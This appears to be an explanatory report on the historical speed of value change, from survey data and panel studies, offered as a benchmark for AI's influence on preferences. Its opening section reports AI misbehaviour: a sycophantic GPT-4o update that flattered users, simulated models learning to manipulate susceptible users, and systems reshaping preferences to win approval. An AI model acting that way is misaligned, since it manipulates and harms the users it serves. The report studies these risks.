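# How fast mass values have changed in the past, and what that says about AI's influence on preferences

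## Why compare AI's influence on values with the past?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that recommend videos, answer questions or keep people company can change what their users want as well as serve it. Values also change without AI. Within a few generations, people in industrial countries changed their views on divorce, churchgoing, women's work and sex before marriage, and many now regard at least some of those changes as progress. One way to judge AI's influence is to ask whether it changes people's values faster than they changed in the past.

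We need a yardstick for AI's influence on values because of how developers build and grade AI systems. The field of AI alignment tries to make these systems act in accordance with human preferences or intentions, and it usually judges success by whether people approve of the result. A system can pass that test by giving people what they want, but also by changing what they want into something easier to provide.

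*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant was trained to increase her future satisfaction, so it soothes her worries about health, having learned that this satisfies her more than encouraging good habits does. Alice ends up eating badly, free of guilt and truly satisfied, though the Alice who made the request might have been horrified. The paper compares eight formal ways to decide which Alice's judgment should count, and finds that each either permits unwanted influence or is so cautious that it often recommends doing nothing.

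Alice is a thought experiment, but approval has misled real developers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that trained an update of GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The small group of users who tried the update liked it, while some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched the update on April 25, 2025. It flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and the company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI reported no measurement of anyone's values, so the episode bears only on the half of Alice's problem in which people approve of a system that is not doing them good.

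In a longer trial, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked with an AI model every weekday for four weeks. Some got versions that sought a relationship, using humor, simulated emotion and personal disclosures, while others got versions that kept their distance. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the advantage had shrunk to 4 points. Even as their appeal faded, these versions left people sadder when conversations ended and more eager to seek AI companionship in future. The month of use had no discernible benefit for psychosocial health. A developer who looked only at the first day's ratings would have missed these changes.

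Wants of this kind can also shift in ways that matter outside the chat window. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, found that 28 days of conversation with AI moved people toward confiding in AI and away from confiding in humans when the conversations turned personal. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed in simulations that models trained for user approval can learn to manipulate susceptible users even when only 2 percent of users are susceptible.

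Economists face the same difficulty when they treat purchases as proof that buyers are better off. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that the more power a system has over how preferences form, the more independent evidence of well-being one should demand.

A change of preference isn't a failure in itself. Teachers, friends and novels all change what people want. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, call preference change natural and worry only about large or rapid shifts that come mainly from the system, especially when they leave a person worse off. But we can't judge whether a shift is large or rapid, in Alice or in a million people like her, without some idea of how much people change anyway.

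### Values, attitudes and preferences

A diner who orders lentils when she could have had steak shows a *preference*, which is what a person wants or would choose. If she tells an interviewer that it is not acceptable to eat meat, she expresses an *attitude*, a view on one specific question. Both may come from a *value*, a lasting view of what matters or is right, such as the belief that animals' lives matter.

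Psychologists make much the same distinctions. Hanel, Foad and Maio (2021), in *Attitudes and Values*, describe attitudes as likes and dislikes toward anything a person can evaluate, from a mosquito to capitalism, and values as abstract ideals that guide a person's life across many situations. Researchers can't observe values directly, so they infer them from attitudes. *Towards a Sociology of Attitudes* accordingly treats values as hidden constructs expressed in specific judgments. Inferring values this way is imprecise. When Hanel and other researchers asked people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom for situations in which equality matters, some thought of treating all children alike, others of equal pay for men and women, and others of abolishing racism. Two people can therefore share a value and disagree on every survey question, and a population can change its answers to one question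 without changing the underlying value.

"Preference" is the least consistently defined of these terms. Economists usually infer preferences from choices. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton et al., 2022) defines the term more broadly, as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that produces a liking or disliking. In alignment theory, a preference is usually whatever developers want the system to satisfy, from a taste in music to a moral conviction. These different meanings cause a good deal of confusion. A person who has come to prefer short videos to long ones has changed a preference, but showing that she has changed her mind about what makes a life go well would take separate evidence.

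Researchers expect values to change more slowly than opinions on current events. One reason is the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's argument that early-life conditions shape people's core values, so a society's values shift mainly as new generations replace old ones. Another is evidence from repeated interviews with the same people. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) examined 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, and found that most changes in people's answers did not last. For example, a news event may change a person's answer one year, but by a later interview she has returned to her usual one.

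This pattern of return depends on the subject. In a follow-up, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) found it in 86 to 91 percent of the data sets on civil liberties, gender and social trust. They suggest that confidence in the branches of government is different, because an election or a political crisis might change it abruptly and permanently.

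Some researchers question this expectation. The General Social Survey panels followed people for only about four years, and *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points to longer-running panels in which attitudes and values do change after major life transitions. Hanel and colleagues consider it unsettled whether values or attitudes change faster.

One experiment gives reason to doubt that values will keep changing slowly. An attack on the value of equality changed people's attitudes to affirmative action more than a direct attack on affirmative action did, probably because people seldom have to defend their values and so have few defenses ready. If so, values may have changed slowly in part because hardly anyone challenged them directly, and a persuasive AI could do so. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), short conversations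 with a persuasive chatbot shifted moral judgments, and the shift was still there after 14 days.

### A standard drawn from history, and three questions it mixes

The proposed standard is whether AI makes values change faster than they did in the past. Suppose, with invented numbers, that approval of some practice has historically risen by half a percentage point a year, and that it rises five points more among people who use an AI system for a year than among similar people who don't. The system has then produced ten years' worth of ordinary change in one year.

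The closest precedent concerns recommender systems, the software that picks what appears in a feed. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed comparing the preference shifts a recommender causes with "natural" ones and flagging large departures for investigation. In the paper's simulation, a recommender trained for long-run engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, against 5.71 for a short-sighted one. But judged by the preferences the simulated users started with, its recommendations were worth about nothing (−0.08, against 1.99 for the short-sighted one). It had moved users toward preferences that were easy to satisfy. Comparing preference shifts can catch this kind of change, whereas judging by engagement alone would make the long-run recommender look like the better product.

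The weak point is the word "natural", and the paper itself raises the question of what it could mean. The paper's stand-in is a recommender that picks items at random, which works for a video feed but makes little sense for a person's view of marriage. Past value change is another possible stand-in, with the advantage that it happened to real populations over decades. But advertisers, missionaries, governments and censors all influenced it, so a system that changes values no faster than they changed in the past may still be doing what a propagandist did.

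It therefore helps to separate three questions that the standard tends to treat as one: is the change unusual, is it harmful, and is it manipulative?

We can tell whether a change in values is unusual, without making a moral judgment, by comparing the present rate of change with a past rate on the same question and in the same units.

Whether a change in values is harmful depends on where people end up and what they lose as a result. Kiley and Vaisey note that in 1972 more than 40 percent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage, and that three decades later this opinion was so rare that the General Social Survey dropped the question. That is a large change by the standards of survey research, but few people would now call it harmful. Slow change can be harmful, and so can the absence of change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises the concern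 that assistants that hold users to their past preferences could slow the normal evolution of a society's values. A standard that checks only whether values are changing too fast would miss this harm.

Whether influence is manipulative depends on the means used, and the speed of a preference change is a poor guide to that. Accounts of manipulation differ, but they commonly describe influence that bypasses a person's judgment or exploits weaknesses in it. Franklin and colleagues distinguish manipulation from preference change in general and from permissible change in particular. Kanwal and Tran report from their earlier research that students' educational preferences changed when someone corrected their false beliefs about learning. Such a change could happen in an afternoon without manipulation. A system that nudged its users toward a sponsor's products over several years could be manipulative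 even though the change was slow.

So a historical standard can show whether AI's influence is unusual, but at best it gives a reason to investigate the other two questions, harm and manipulation. It is still useful because anyone with a survey and a control group can measure the pace of change, whereas harm to a person's values is hard to define and manipulation is hard to observe from outside. A randomized trial on its own shows how far an AI system moves people, but not whether that is a lot.

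### Why industrialization and mass media

Industrialization and the mass media are closer matches for AI than a shock such as the 2008 financial crisis, which Hanel and colleagues mention and which left young Europeans more attached to tradition and the status quo. People wait out a crisis, but AI looks more like something they will live with. Industrialization and the mass media both eventually reached whole populations, so their effects could appear in national averages and not only among enthusiasts. Both also changed daily life. Factories took work out of the home and drew families into towns, while newspapers, radio and television showed people at home what distant people thought and how they lived.

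AI is already following the same path. In a British sample that Kirk and colleagues recruited to match the census, 33 percent had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4 percent did so daily. Most of them used general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, and only 5 percent used products designed for companionship.

Each comparison fails in at least one respect. Industrialization, for example, changed values largely as a by-product. A cotton mill changed its workers' views of family and time by changing their circumstances, but its machinery did not adjust itself based on whether those views had become more convenient. An AI system trained on its users' approval does receive that kind of feedback, which is why Carroll and colleagues expect systems optimized for future satisfaction to push people toward being easier to satisfy.

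Mass media had to send much the same message to everyone they tried to persuade. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that advertising and propaganda must appeal broadly, while a model that knows a user's values and vulnerabilities can fit its influence to that person. This also makes AI's influence harder to measure. A broadcaster that pushes a whole country in one direction moves the national average, but if an AI system pushes half its users one way and half the opposite way, the average may not change even though nearly everyone's values have.

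Nobody appears to have published a threshold for how fast is too fast. Kanwal and Tran come closest with their principle of "bounded influence", which would cap how far and how fast a person's preferences shift, relative to what would have happened under some reference system. They give no number for either cap and list choosing the numbers as an open research question. Any comparison with history therefore has to draw on separate bodies of research that weren't designed to be compared. Historians and survey researchers describe changes in populations over decades, often in percentage points, while experimenters describe changes in volunteers over minutes or weeks, on rating scales they choose themselves, and seldom check a year later whether the changes lasted.

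## How is the speed of value change measured?

Most figures for the speed of value change come from *repeated cross-sectional surveys*, in which researchers ask a new sample of the population the same question every few years. If 40 percent of one sample find divorce acceptable and 45 percent of another do ten years later, approval has risen by an average of half a percentage point a year. Because different people answer each time, the two percentages can't show whether people changed their minds or younger people with different views replaced older ones.

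### The World Values Survey

The broadest of these surveys is the World Values Survey (WVS), which Ronald Inglehart started in 1981 as an outgrowth of a European project. It has completed seven rounds of interviews, or waves: 1981–84, 1990–94, 1995–98, 1999–2004, 2005–09, 2010–14 and 2017–22. More than 120 countries have taken part, though few in every wave. For the seventh wave, the WVS required an effective sample of 1,200 adults in most countries, meaning one as informative as 1,200 adults picked at random.

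A sample of that size gives a good estimate of a country's values at one date but a poor estimate of how fast they are changing. When about half the population holds a view, chance can put the result off by nearly 3 percentage points, and the difference between two such surveys off by 4. A trend of half a point a year would take about eight years to exceed that error. Researchers therefore use long series of surveys, data from many countries at once or larger samples. For the current wave, the South African team interviewed roughly three times as many people as teams in other countries do, according to Riksbankens Jubileumsfond's *Tracking the Pulse of the People*.

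The World Values Survey questionnaire for wave 7 covers most of the relevant subjects. Interviewers asked respondents how important family, work and religion are in their lives. They asked whether people have a duty to society to have children, whether work should come first even if it means less spare time, and whether men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. Respondents rated the importance of God from 1 to 10 and said how often they attend religious services. They also rated divorce, abortion, homosexuality, casual sex and sex before marriage from 1 ("never justifiable") to 10 ("always justifiable").

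To turn answers on a ten-point scale into a percentage, a researcher has to choose a cut-off, and that choice can greatly change the result. In the World Values Survey's (2024) unweighted American data for wave 7, 35 percent of those who answered the question on homosexuality chose 10, "always justifiable". If approval means 6 or higher, the figure is 57 percent, and if it means anything above 1, "never justifiable", it is 83 percent. A population that moved from 1 to 4 over a generation would show a large change if approval meant anything above 1, and no change under the other two definitions.

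Missing answers cause a similar but smaller problem. In the World Values Survey's (2024) Russian data, 56 percent of those who answered rated sex before marriage at 6 or higher. Counting the 4 percent who gave no usable answer as not approving lowers this to 54 percent. If approval changes by half a percentage point a year, that difference is equal to several years of change.

An eighth wave, under way since January 2024, began with Canada and Thailand, and the World Values Survey (2025) hopes to cover more than 80 countries. Much of Europe is joining late. European Values Study's *Survey 2026* dates the first interviews of its own new round to December 2025, in one country, with others following through 2026. As of June 2026, the World Values Survey news page had announced no release of wave 8 data, so the public record ended with wave 7. Nearly all of that wave's interviews took place before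 OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The survey is therefore a good source for how fast values moved before people began talking to chatbots, but it offers almost no public data on the years since.

### Points, log-odds and standard deviations

This report usually measures speed in percentage points per year, the easiest unit to understand. In this unit, a rise from 5 to 10 percent counts the same as a rise from 50 to 55 percent, even though the number of supporters doubles in the first case and grows by only a tenth in the second.

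*Log-odds* capture that difference. The odds are the share of people who approve divided by the share who don't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A rise in approval from 5 to 10 percent moves the odds from 1/19 to 1/9, which increases the log-odds by 0.75. A rise from 50 to 55 percent moves the odds from 1 to 11/9, which increases the log-odds by only 0.20.

A third unit, *standard deviations per decade*, divides the change by the typical spread of people's answers. It suits questions with a scale, because it allows a comparison between a four-step question and a ten-step one. In the American data on homosexuality the standard deviation is about 3.4 steps, so a rise of a third of a step in the average over ten years would be about 0.1 standard deviations per decade. If each of the two rises above took ten years, their pace would be:

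| Change over ten years | Points per year | Log-odds per year | Standard deviations per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.23 |
| 50% to 55% | 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.10 |

(The last column uses the spread of answers at the start.)

A trend can appear to accelerate only because of the unit used to measure it. Suppose approval of some practice grows at a steady 0.1 log-odds a year. Approval takes seven and a half years to rise from 5 to 10 percent, but only two years to rise from 50 to 55 percent. The second rise is nearly four times as fast in percentage points per year, even though the rate in log-odds is the same. Anyone who compares the spread of a view in the AI era with its slow beginnings decades ago could mistake this apparent acceleration for an effect of AI.

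### Cultural distance and the Cultural Churn study

All three units describe one question at a time. To measure how far a whole set of values has moved, researchers have borrowed the fixation index from genetics, where it describes how much two populations differ in the frequency of their genes. In *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020) applied it to answers in the WVS. The result, *cultural distance*, is the share of all variation in answers that lies between two groups. It is 0 if both groups answer alike, and 1 if everyone within each group agrees but the two groups differ on every question.

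For a yes-or-no question and two samples of equal size, the distance is the variance between the samples divided by the total variance. If *p* and *q* are the shares who say yes in each sample, and *m* is their average, the variance between the samples is ((*p* − *q*)/2)² and the total variance is *m*(1 − *m*). If 40 percent say yes in one sample and 60 percent in the other, the distance is 0.01/0.25, or 0.04.

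There is some evidence that these numbers are related to how people behave. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* cites a study of four pastoralist groups in Kenya in which groups further apart on this measure cooperated less.

The two samples can also come from the same country at different dates. Kay (2023) used the method this way in *Cultural change fast and slow* because earlier research had mostly followed single dimensions of culture. The 2025 preprint *Cultural Churn* extends the idea to 71 countries and six waves of the WVS, from 1989 to 2022. It draws on 145 questions, though each comparison can use only those asked in a country in both waves.

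The scores vary widely. The *Cultural Churn* supplement gives Canada .004 for its single interval, while the United States averages .014 over five intervals and never exceeds .018. Latvia scored .081 between the second and third waves. India went from .015 in one interval to .100 in the next.

These figures can be compared with distances between countries. *Social networks are shaped by culturally contingent assessments of social competence*, a study of students in an American MBA program, lists distances of .025 to .192 between the United States and the international students' home countries. The typical change in the United States from one wave to the next is a little over half the distance to the nearest of those countries. Latvia's change over time was more than three times that distance. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different waves and sets of questions.

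The scores are easier to interpret as percentage points. If every question were a yes-or-no question with opinion near an even split, a score of .004 would correspond to a shift of about 6 points on each, .014 to about 12, .081 to about 28 and .100 to about 32. Because the score rises with the square of the shift, a steady drift in one direction scores about four times as much over ten years as over five, so dividing a churn score by the number of years doesn't give a usable yearly speed.

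The index also doesn't show the direction of change, so a country that becomes more religious can get the same score as one that becomes less religious. But it compares the full distribution of answers, not just the average, so it can detect a split toward both extremes, which personalized AI influence might produce.

Values changed more in countries that developed faster. In the supplement's preregistered models, a country whose growth in income per person was one standard deviation higher had about 0.39 standard deviations more churn. For growth in the human development index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, the figure was 0.46. Values also tended to change more in poorer countries and in "tight" cultures, which have strict norms and little tolerance for breaking them. These are correlations across a few dozen countries, so they don't show whether development changes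 values, values change development, or something else drives both.

The link with a country's starting wealth is also less robust than the link with growth. The study reran its analysis under thousands of combinations of control variables. Starting income per person had a noticeable effect in 87 percent of them when the earliest interval was included, but in only 33 percent without it. That interval had the highest average churn, and ten countries have data only for that interval. Six of the ten, including Latvia, had just emerged from communist rule. Latvia's .081 therefore describes a society whose political and economic system had collapsed, and it would be a poor choice as an upper limit on how fast values normally change.

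The study checked in two ways whether bad data could explain the churn. First, it recalculated the index using only the 45 questions asked consistently from wave 2 to wave 7, and the results were close to the original (a standardized coefficient of 0.88). Second, it looked for careless respondents, who give the same answer to a whole block of questions, and found no meaningful relation between their numbers and churn. The second test suggests that inattention isn't the cause, but it can't detect a change in who was interviewed or how. A jump like India's, from .015 to .100, could reflect a change in the country or in the survey, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

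### What can fake or hide a change

Small changes in question wording are an obvious possible reason for shifts in survey answers. Economists have made hundreds of comparisons using a long-running question about whether most people can be trusted. *The volatility of survey measures of culture and its consequences* (Zanella and Bellani, 2024) quotes the alternative answer as "you can't be too careful". The wave 7 questionnaire has "you need to be very careful", which different people may choose.

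Measured change also depends on which answers a survey offers. In Egypt in 2018, 67 percent of people strongly agreed that men have more right than women to scarce jobs, and another 22 percent agreed, according to the World Values Survey (2023). These answers come from a five-step scale, but the data also include a three-step version that combines the two groups into 89 percent who agree. If everyone who strongly agreed moved to "agree", the five-step version would show a large change and the three-step version would show none. Another question lets people pick up to five qualities that children should learn from a list of eleven. If tolerance becomes more popular, some people can drop obedience to make room for it, even though they value obedience as much as before.

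Poor translation affects measures of how fast values change less than it affects comparisons between countries. A clumsy Arabic version of a question distorts every Egyptian survey that uses it, so much of the distortion cancels when we compare one year with another. But if somebody improves the translation between waves, the effect of the new wording can be mistaken for a change in values.

Samples change as well. The European Values Study, the WVS's sister survey, allowed quota samples in its early waves, so interviewers who needed a set number of, say, young women could pick whoever was easy to reach. According to the study's *EVS Methodology*, it has accepted only random samples since 2008. Even a carefully planned sample can end up lopsided. WVS Indonesia's *The World Values Survey* lists 1,370 women among the 2,306 people interviewed for wave 8, or 59 percent. If women were 10 points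 more religious than men, the imbalance alone would raise the country's measured religiosity by almost a point. Weighting can correct for sex, age and other traits that a census records, but not for any tendency of devout or lonely people to agree to an interview more often.

People also adjust their answers toward what they think is acceptable. Someone who has no objection to casual sex may not want to say so to an interviewer. As a view becomes respectable, more of the people who already held it will admit it, and the survey will record a faster change than the one in people's private views. Moving from interviews to web forms can have a similar effect all at once. Until 2012 the WVS relied mainly on face-to-face interviews with printed questionnaires. In wave 7, about 10 percent of respondents answered online and 5 percent by post.

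Some questions are missing altogether, probably because they are too sensitive. Egypt's wave 7 data contain no answers on whether homosexuality, sex before marriage or casual sex can be justified. Egypt's average churn score, .075, is one of the highest, but the most recent score in that average can't reflect any change on those questions.

Zanella and Bellani's study of nine common measures of culture, across six survey waves and 110 countries, gives a sense of how much these problems add up to. In a typical country, trust deviated from its long-run average by about 30 percent, and respect, obedience, hard work and belief in equality by about 20 percent. For trust, that means swings of about 9 percentage points in a country where 30 percent of people usually trust others. Differences between waves were nearly 60 percent as large as differences between countries, which is a lot for something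 that economists often treat as nearly fixed.

Zanella and Bellani don't think this is all noise, because most of the measures also show significant trends within countries. But they raise a deeper problem with scales, which is that surveys don't measure how far apart the answers are. Suppose everyone calls religion "rather important" in one wave, and in the next, half say "very important" and half "not very important". The average stays the same if the steps between answers are equal, but falls if the step down means more to people than the step up. Different assumptions about the steps can therefore turn the same answers into a decline, a rise or no change. Yes-or-no questions don't have this problem, which is a good reason to prefer them when measuring pace.

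AI has added a source of error to online surveys, because nobody sees whether respondents chose their own answers or had a chatbot do it. Suppose half the population finds divorce acceptable, and 5 percent of respondents hand the form to a chatbot that always approves. The measured share rises by 2.5 points, or five years' worth of change at half a point a year, although nobody's view has changed. The test for careless respondents would probably miss this, since a chatbot can easily vary its answers from one question to the next. Online panels that pay volunteers are more exposed than surveys that invite a random sample of addresses, and face-to-face interviews at the door are less exposed than either. This error is especially serious for a study of AI's influence, because it would grow as AI use grows and look exactly like the effect under study.

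### What behavior can stand in for

Hardly any national surveys of values exist from before the middle of the twentieth century, so historians of earlier periods have to infer values from what people did, such as when they married, how many children they had, and whether they went to church. Parish and civil registers can cover whole populations year by year, and the marriages and births they record, unlike survey answers, aren't influenced by a wish to please an interviewer.

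But behavior depends on what people can do as well as what they want. Births may fall because couples want fewer children, because more of their children survive, or because contraception has become available. Couples may delay marriage because they can't afford a home. A new law can multiply divorces within a year without changing opinion about divorce, since the couples may have wanted to part for a decade. Church attendance may reflect faith, but in a village where the landlord notices who is absent, people also attend out of caution.

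Behavior can also stay the same while values change. A woman who no longer believes may keep going to services for the music or for her mother's sake. The WVS is useful here because it asks about both attendance and the importance of God. Attendance is a reasonable guide to belief in the years just before the survey began, but only where the two have moved together for decades. The further back we go, the less we can assume that they were related in the same way.

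Some records are better evidence of values than others. By comparing couples' wedding dates with the date of their first child's baptism, historians can estimate how many brides were already pregnant. This gives evidence about sex before marriage that doesn't depend on what couples admitted, but people who broke the rule may still have believed in it. A historian has a stronger case for a change in values when several kinds of behavior shift together and no change in law, income or technology explains them all. Even then, the speed at which behavior changed doesn't measure how fast the value changed. A law or a recession can make decades of changing opinion show up in behavior within a few years, or delay the effects until long after people have changed their minds.

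## Do people change their minds, or do new generations replace old ones?

A country's average view can change even if nobody in it changes their mind. Suppose everyone born before 1940 always condemned sex before marriage, and everyone born later always accepted it. Acceptance would rise every year as the older group died. An AI system that talks to adults, by contrast, can shift the average only by changing their minds. So before we compare its influence with a historical trend, we need to know how much of that trend came from changed minds.

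### Two models of a person's answers

Sociologists describe the two possibilities as models of how one person answers the same question year after year. In the *settled dispositions* model, as Kiley and Vaisey write it, the answer at time *t* is

*y*ₜ = *U* + *v*ₜ

where *U* is a view that the person formed by early adulthood and *v*ₜ is whatever happens to affect the answer that day, such as a news story or a misread question. In the *active updating* model, the answer is

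*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *v*ₜ

so each new influence becomes part of the starting point for the next answer.

A person's answers can change between interviews under both models, but the models differ on whether the changes last. For example, a man who disapproves of divorce might soften when his sister leaves a violent husband. If his disposition is settled, he answers more leniently for a while and then drifts back to his old view, whereas if he updates, he keeps the milder view until something else changes it.

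If adults change their minds, views across a whole country can shift in every age group within a few years, rather than over the decades it takes for new generations to replace old ones.

### Splitting a trend into two parts

Repeated surveys also record when each person was born. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, use this information to split a trend in two, with a method by the sociologist Glen Firebaugh. The method fits a straight-line model to everyone's answers:

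approval = *a* + *b* × survey year + *c* × birth year

The slope *b* shows how much approval rises per year among people born in the same year. The slope *c* shows how much more approval there is, at any one date, among people born a year later. The two parts of the trend are then:

- within-cohort change = *b* × (last survey year − first survey year)
- cohort replacement = *c* × (average birth year in the last survey − average birth year in the first)

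As a hypothetical example, suppose *b* is 0.3 percentage points per survey year and *c* is 0.4 points per birth year. If the surveys are 20 years apart and the average birth year has moved forward by 18 years, within-cohort change contributes 6 points (0.3 × 20) and cohort replacement contributes 7.2 (0.4 × 18), for a total rise of 13.2 points.

Within-cohort change is a net figure, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. A cohort's average can also shift without anyone changing their mind, through immigration or because people with a particular view die at a higher rate.

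A deeper problem is that the method separates only two of three possible causes. People may change as they get older (an age effect), events may move everyone at once (a period effect), or people born at different times may differ for life (a cohort effect). But a person's age is the survey year minus the birth year, so we can't vary one of the three while holding the other two constant. *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* (Fosse and Winship, 2019) shows that we can add any number to the yearly age and cohort effects, subtract it from the yearly period effect, and get exactly the same predictions.

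Two explanations fit the data in the invented example perfectly. In the first, events raise approval by 0.3 points a year, each birth year is 0.4 points more approving than the last, and aging has no effect. In the second, events raise approval by 0.7 points a year, aging lowers it by 0.4 points a year, and generations don't differ. If the second is right, the 7.2 points that the method attributes to cohort replacement are due to events. The method's estimate of replacement therefore mixes cohort and age effects, and its estimate of within-cohort change mixes period and age effects.

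More sophisticated statistics don't remove the problem. *Methodological insights in Bayesian Age-Period-Cohort analysis* (2025), an analysis of Puerto Rico's falling birth rate, notes that every such model needs an added constraint. Following the same people for years doesn't solve it either, since they grow older while events unfold. Fosse and Winship recommend making defensible assumptions and seeing how far they narrow the answer. In the invented example, if we are confident that aging lowers approval by at most 0.1 points a year, the cohort effect must be at least 0.3.

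The ambiguity affects only steady, straight-line trends. If approval jumps in a single year at every age, neither aging nor generational replacement can explain it. An abrupt shift after the launch of an AI product would therefore be easier to recognize than a slow drift, though the timing alone wouldn't prove that the product caused it.

### How fast replacement can go

There is a limit to how fast generational replacement can change average values. If people enter the adult population at 18 and die at 78, and the population stays the same size, newcomers replace about one adult in sixty each year. If the newcomers' approval rate for something is 40 percentage points higher than that of the people who die, the national average rises by 40/60, or about 0.67 points a year.

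Even if everyone entering the population approved and everyone leaving it disapproved, generational replacement would raise average approval by only about 1.7 points a year. If approval rises steadily by 2 points a year or more, some people must be changing their minds, unless migration or a change in the survey explains the rise.

Real populations have baby booms and rising life expectancy, so one in sixty is only a rule of thumb, but American data suggest it is about right. Downey's *Do People Get More Conservative With Age?* combines 53 questions from the General Social Survey into a single measure of conservatism. In every decade since the 1970s, the oldest respondents gave conservative answers 15 to 25 points more often than the youngest. Dividing that gap by sixty gives an expected decline from replacement of 0.25 to 0.42 points a year. Downey estimates that replacement lowered conservatism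 by 11.8 points between 1972 and 2024, or 0.23 a year. The rule slightly overestimates the decline, probably because not everyone who dies is among the oldest.

People changing their minds accounted for only another 4.6 points of the decline. Older people were more conservative than younger people, even though people on average became slightly more liberal as they aged.

Replacement also continues long after its cause has ended. Even if every cohort that comes of age from now on held identical views, the national average would keep moving for decades, until the older cohorts had died. So some of the value change that surveys record during the AI era will be a delayed effect of how people grew up in the 1950s or 1970s.

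### What repeated interviews show

The best evidence on changed minds comes from panels, surveys that interview the same people several times. Kiley and Vaisey's test needs three interviews. If people are settled, their first and second answers are equally good guides to the third. If they update, the second answer is the better guide. The test fits this equation:

expected *y*₃ = α + β[φ*y*₂ + (1 − φ)*y*₁]

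Here β measures how well the earlier answers predict the last one. The weight φ is 0.5 if both earlier answers count equally, and closer to 1 if the more recent answer counts more.

One of Kiley and Vaisey's examples is the question of whether a woman who becomes pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 Americans who answered three times, 257 changed their answer between the first interview and the second. In the third interview, 147 of them gave the new answer again. If all of the changes had been temporary, about half, or 129, would have done so by chance. Kiley and Vaisey take the extra 18 people, less than 1 percent of the sample, as evidence of lasting change.

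That is a low estimate. If 37 people had changed their minds for good and half of the other 220 had repeated their new answer by chance, the total repeating it would also be 147. But 37 people are only 1.6 percent of the sample, and by the one-in-sixty rule, death and coming of age replace about twice that share of adults in the two years between interviews.

And this question showed more lasting change than most. Kiley and Vaisey examined 183 questions and found no sign of lasting change on 75 of them, including many on abortion, race and gender. On most of the others, they estimated that less than 1 percent of people made a lasting change over two years, and on none did they estimate more than 5 percent.

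The test cannot detect a shift that moves everyone equally, because the constant α absorbs it. This matters for AI because if the whole country used a chatbot that made each person half a step more accepting of divorce, φ would stay the same. The results show that few people changed their position relative to others, but not whether everyone shifted together.

Vaisey and Kiley help fill this gap. They tested the same questions separately in three panels, which gave them 536 data sets, and compared models that used all three of each person's answers. The settled model fit better in 71 percent of the data sets and the updating model in 16 percent; the rest were inconclusive. A stricter model, in which individuals stay settled and the population's average also stays fixed, still fit acceptably in 83 percent. So for most questions, any shared drift over four years was also small.

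Only three items, all behaviors rather than views, favored updating in all three panels: reading a newspaper, owning a gun and going to bars. Religious behavior, such as going to church, showed updating in half of its data sets. This is another reason not to treat behavior as a direct record of values, since friends or possessions, such as a gun, can sustain a new habit.

Four years is a short time in which to detect people changing their minds. Lersch's *Change in personal culture over the life course* used panels that followed people for up to 36 years in Australia, Britain, Germany, Switzerland and the United States. Of its 428 measures, 297 best fit a model of gradual, lasting change in individuals, and 112 best fit the settled model. But the changes were small, averaging about 0.07 standard deviations per decade. On a yes-or-no question that splits the population evenly, that would be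 about 0.35 percentage points a year if everyone moved in the same direction, and less if some changes canceled out.

These results conflict less than they seem to. In *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues argue that researchers had been counting how many questions show any change when they should have measured how much change there is. They applied one measure to 609 items from seven panels in the same five countries. After setting aside temporary fluctuations, they divided the remaining variation in answers into lasting differences among people and lasting change within them. Change within people typically accounted for 9 percent of this variation, and for no more than 26 percent on any item. Its share was lowest for subjects such as religious identity and gender roles, and highest for questions about things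 that had themselves changed, such as confidence in a particular government.

A share of nine percent can accompany a large trend. Measured as cultural distance, even a move from 40 to 60 percent approval is only 4 percent of all the variation in answers.

Views are more flexible in youth. On several of Kiley and Vaisey's questions, including whether most people can be trusted, evidence of updating disappeared after age 30. On a few, such as whether aging parents should live with their children, older people updated more, perhaps because they had only recently faced the question. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (*Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, 2023) followed German peace activists and a representative sample of Germans, and found that values keep developing in adulthood, but more slowly than earlier in life.

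World Values Survey data suggest that the general pattern holds more widely. Between 1981 and 2020, answers to most of 56 questions changed little in Argentina, Australia, Canada, Japan, Mexico, South Africa, Sweden and the United States. On subjects people find hard to discuss, such as abortion and euthanasia, differences between cohorts tended to explain most of the change. Change within cohorts mattered more on less delicate subjects, such as confidence in institutions and how to raise children. This is only indirect evidence about individuals, but it suggests that the most sensitive views are among the hardest for adults to revise.

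### A settled view or a well-practiced one?

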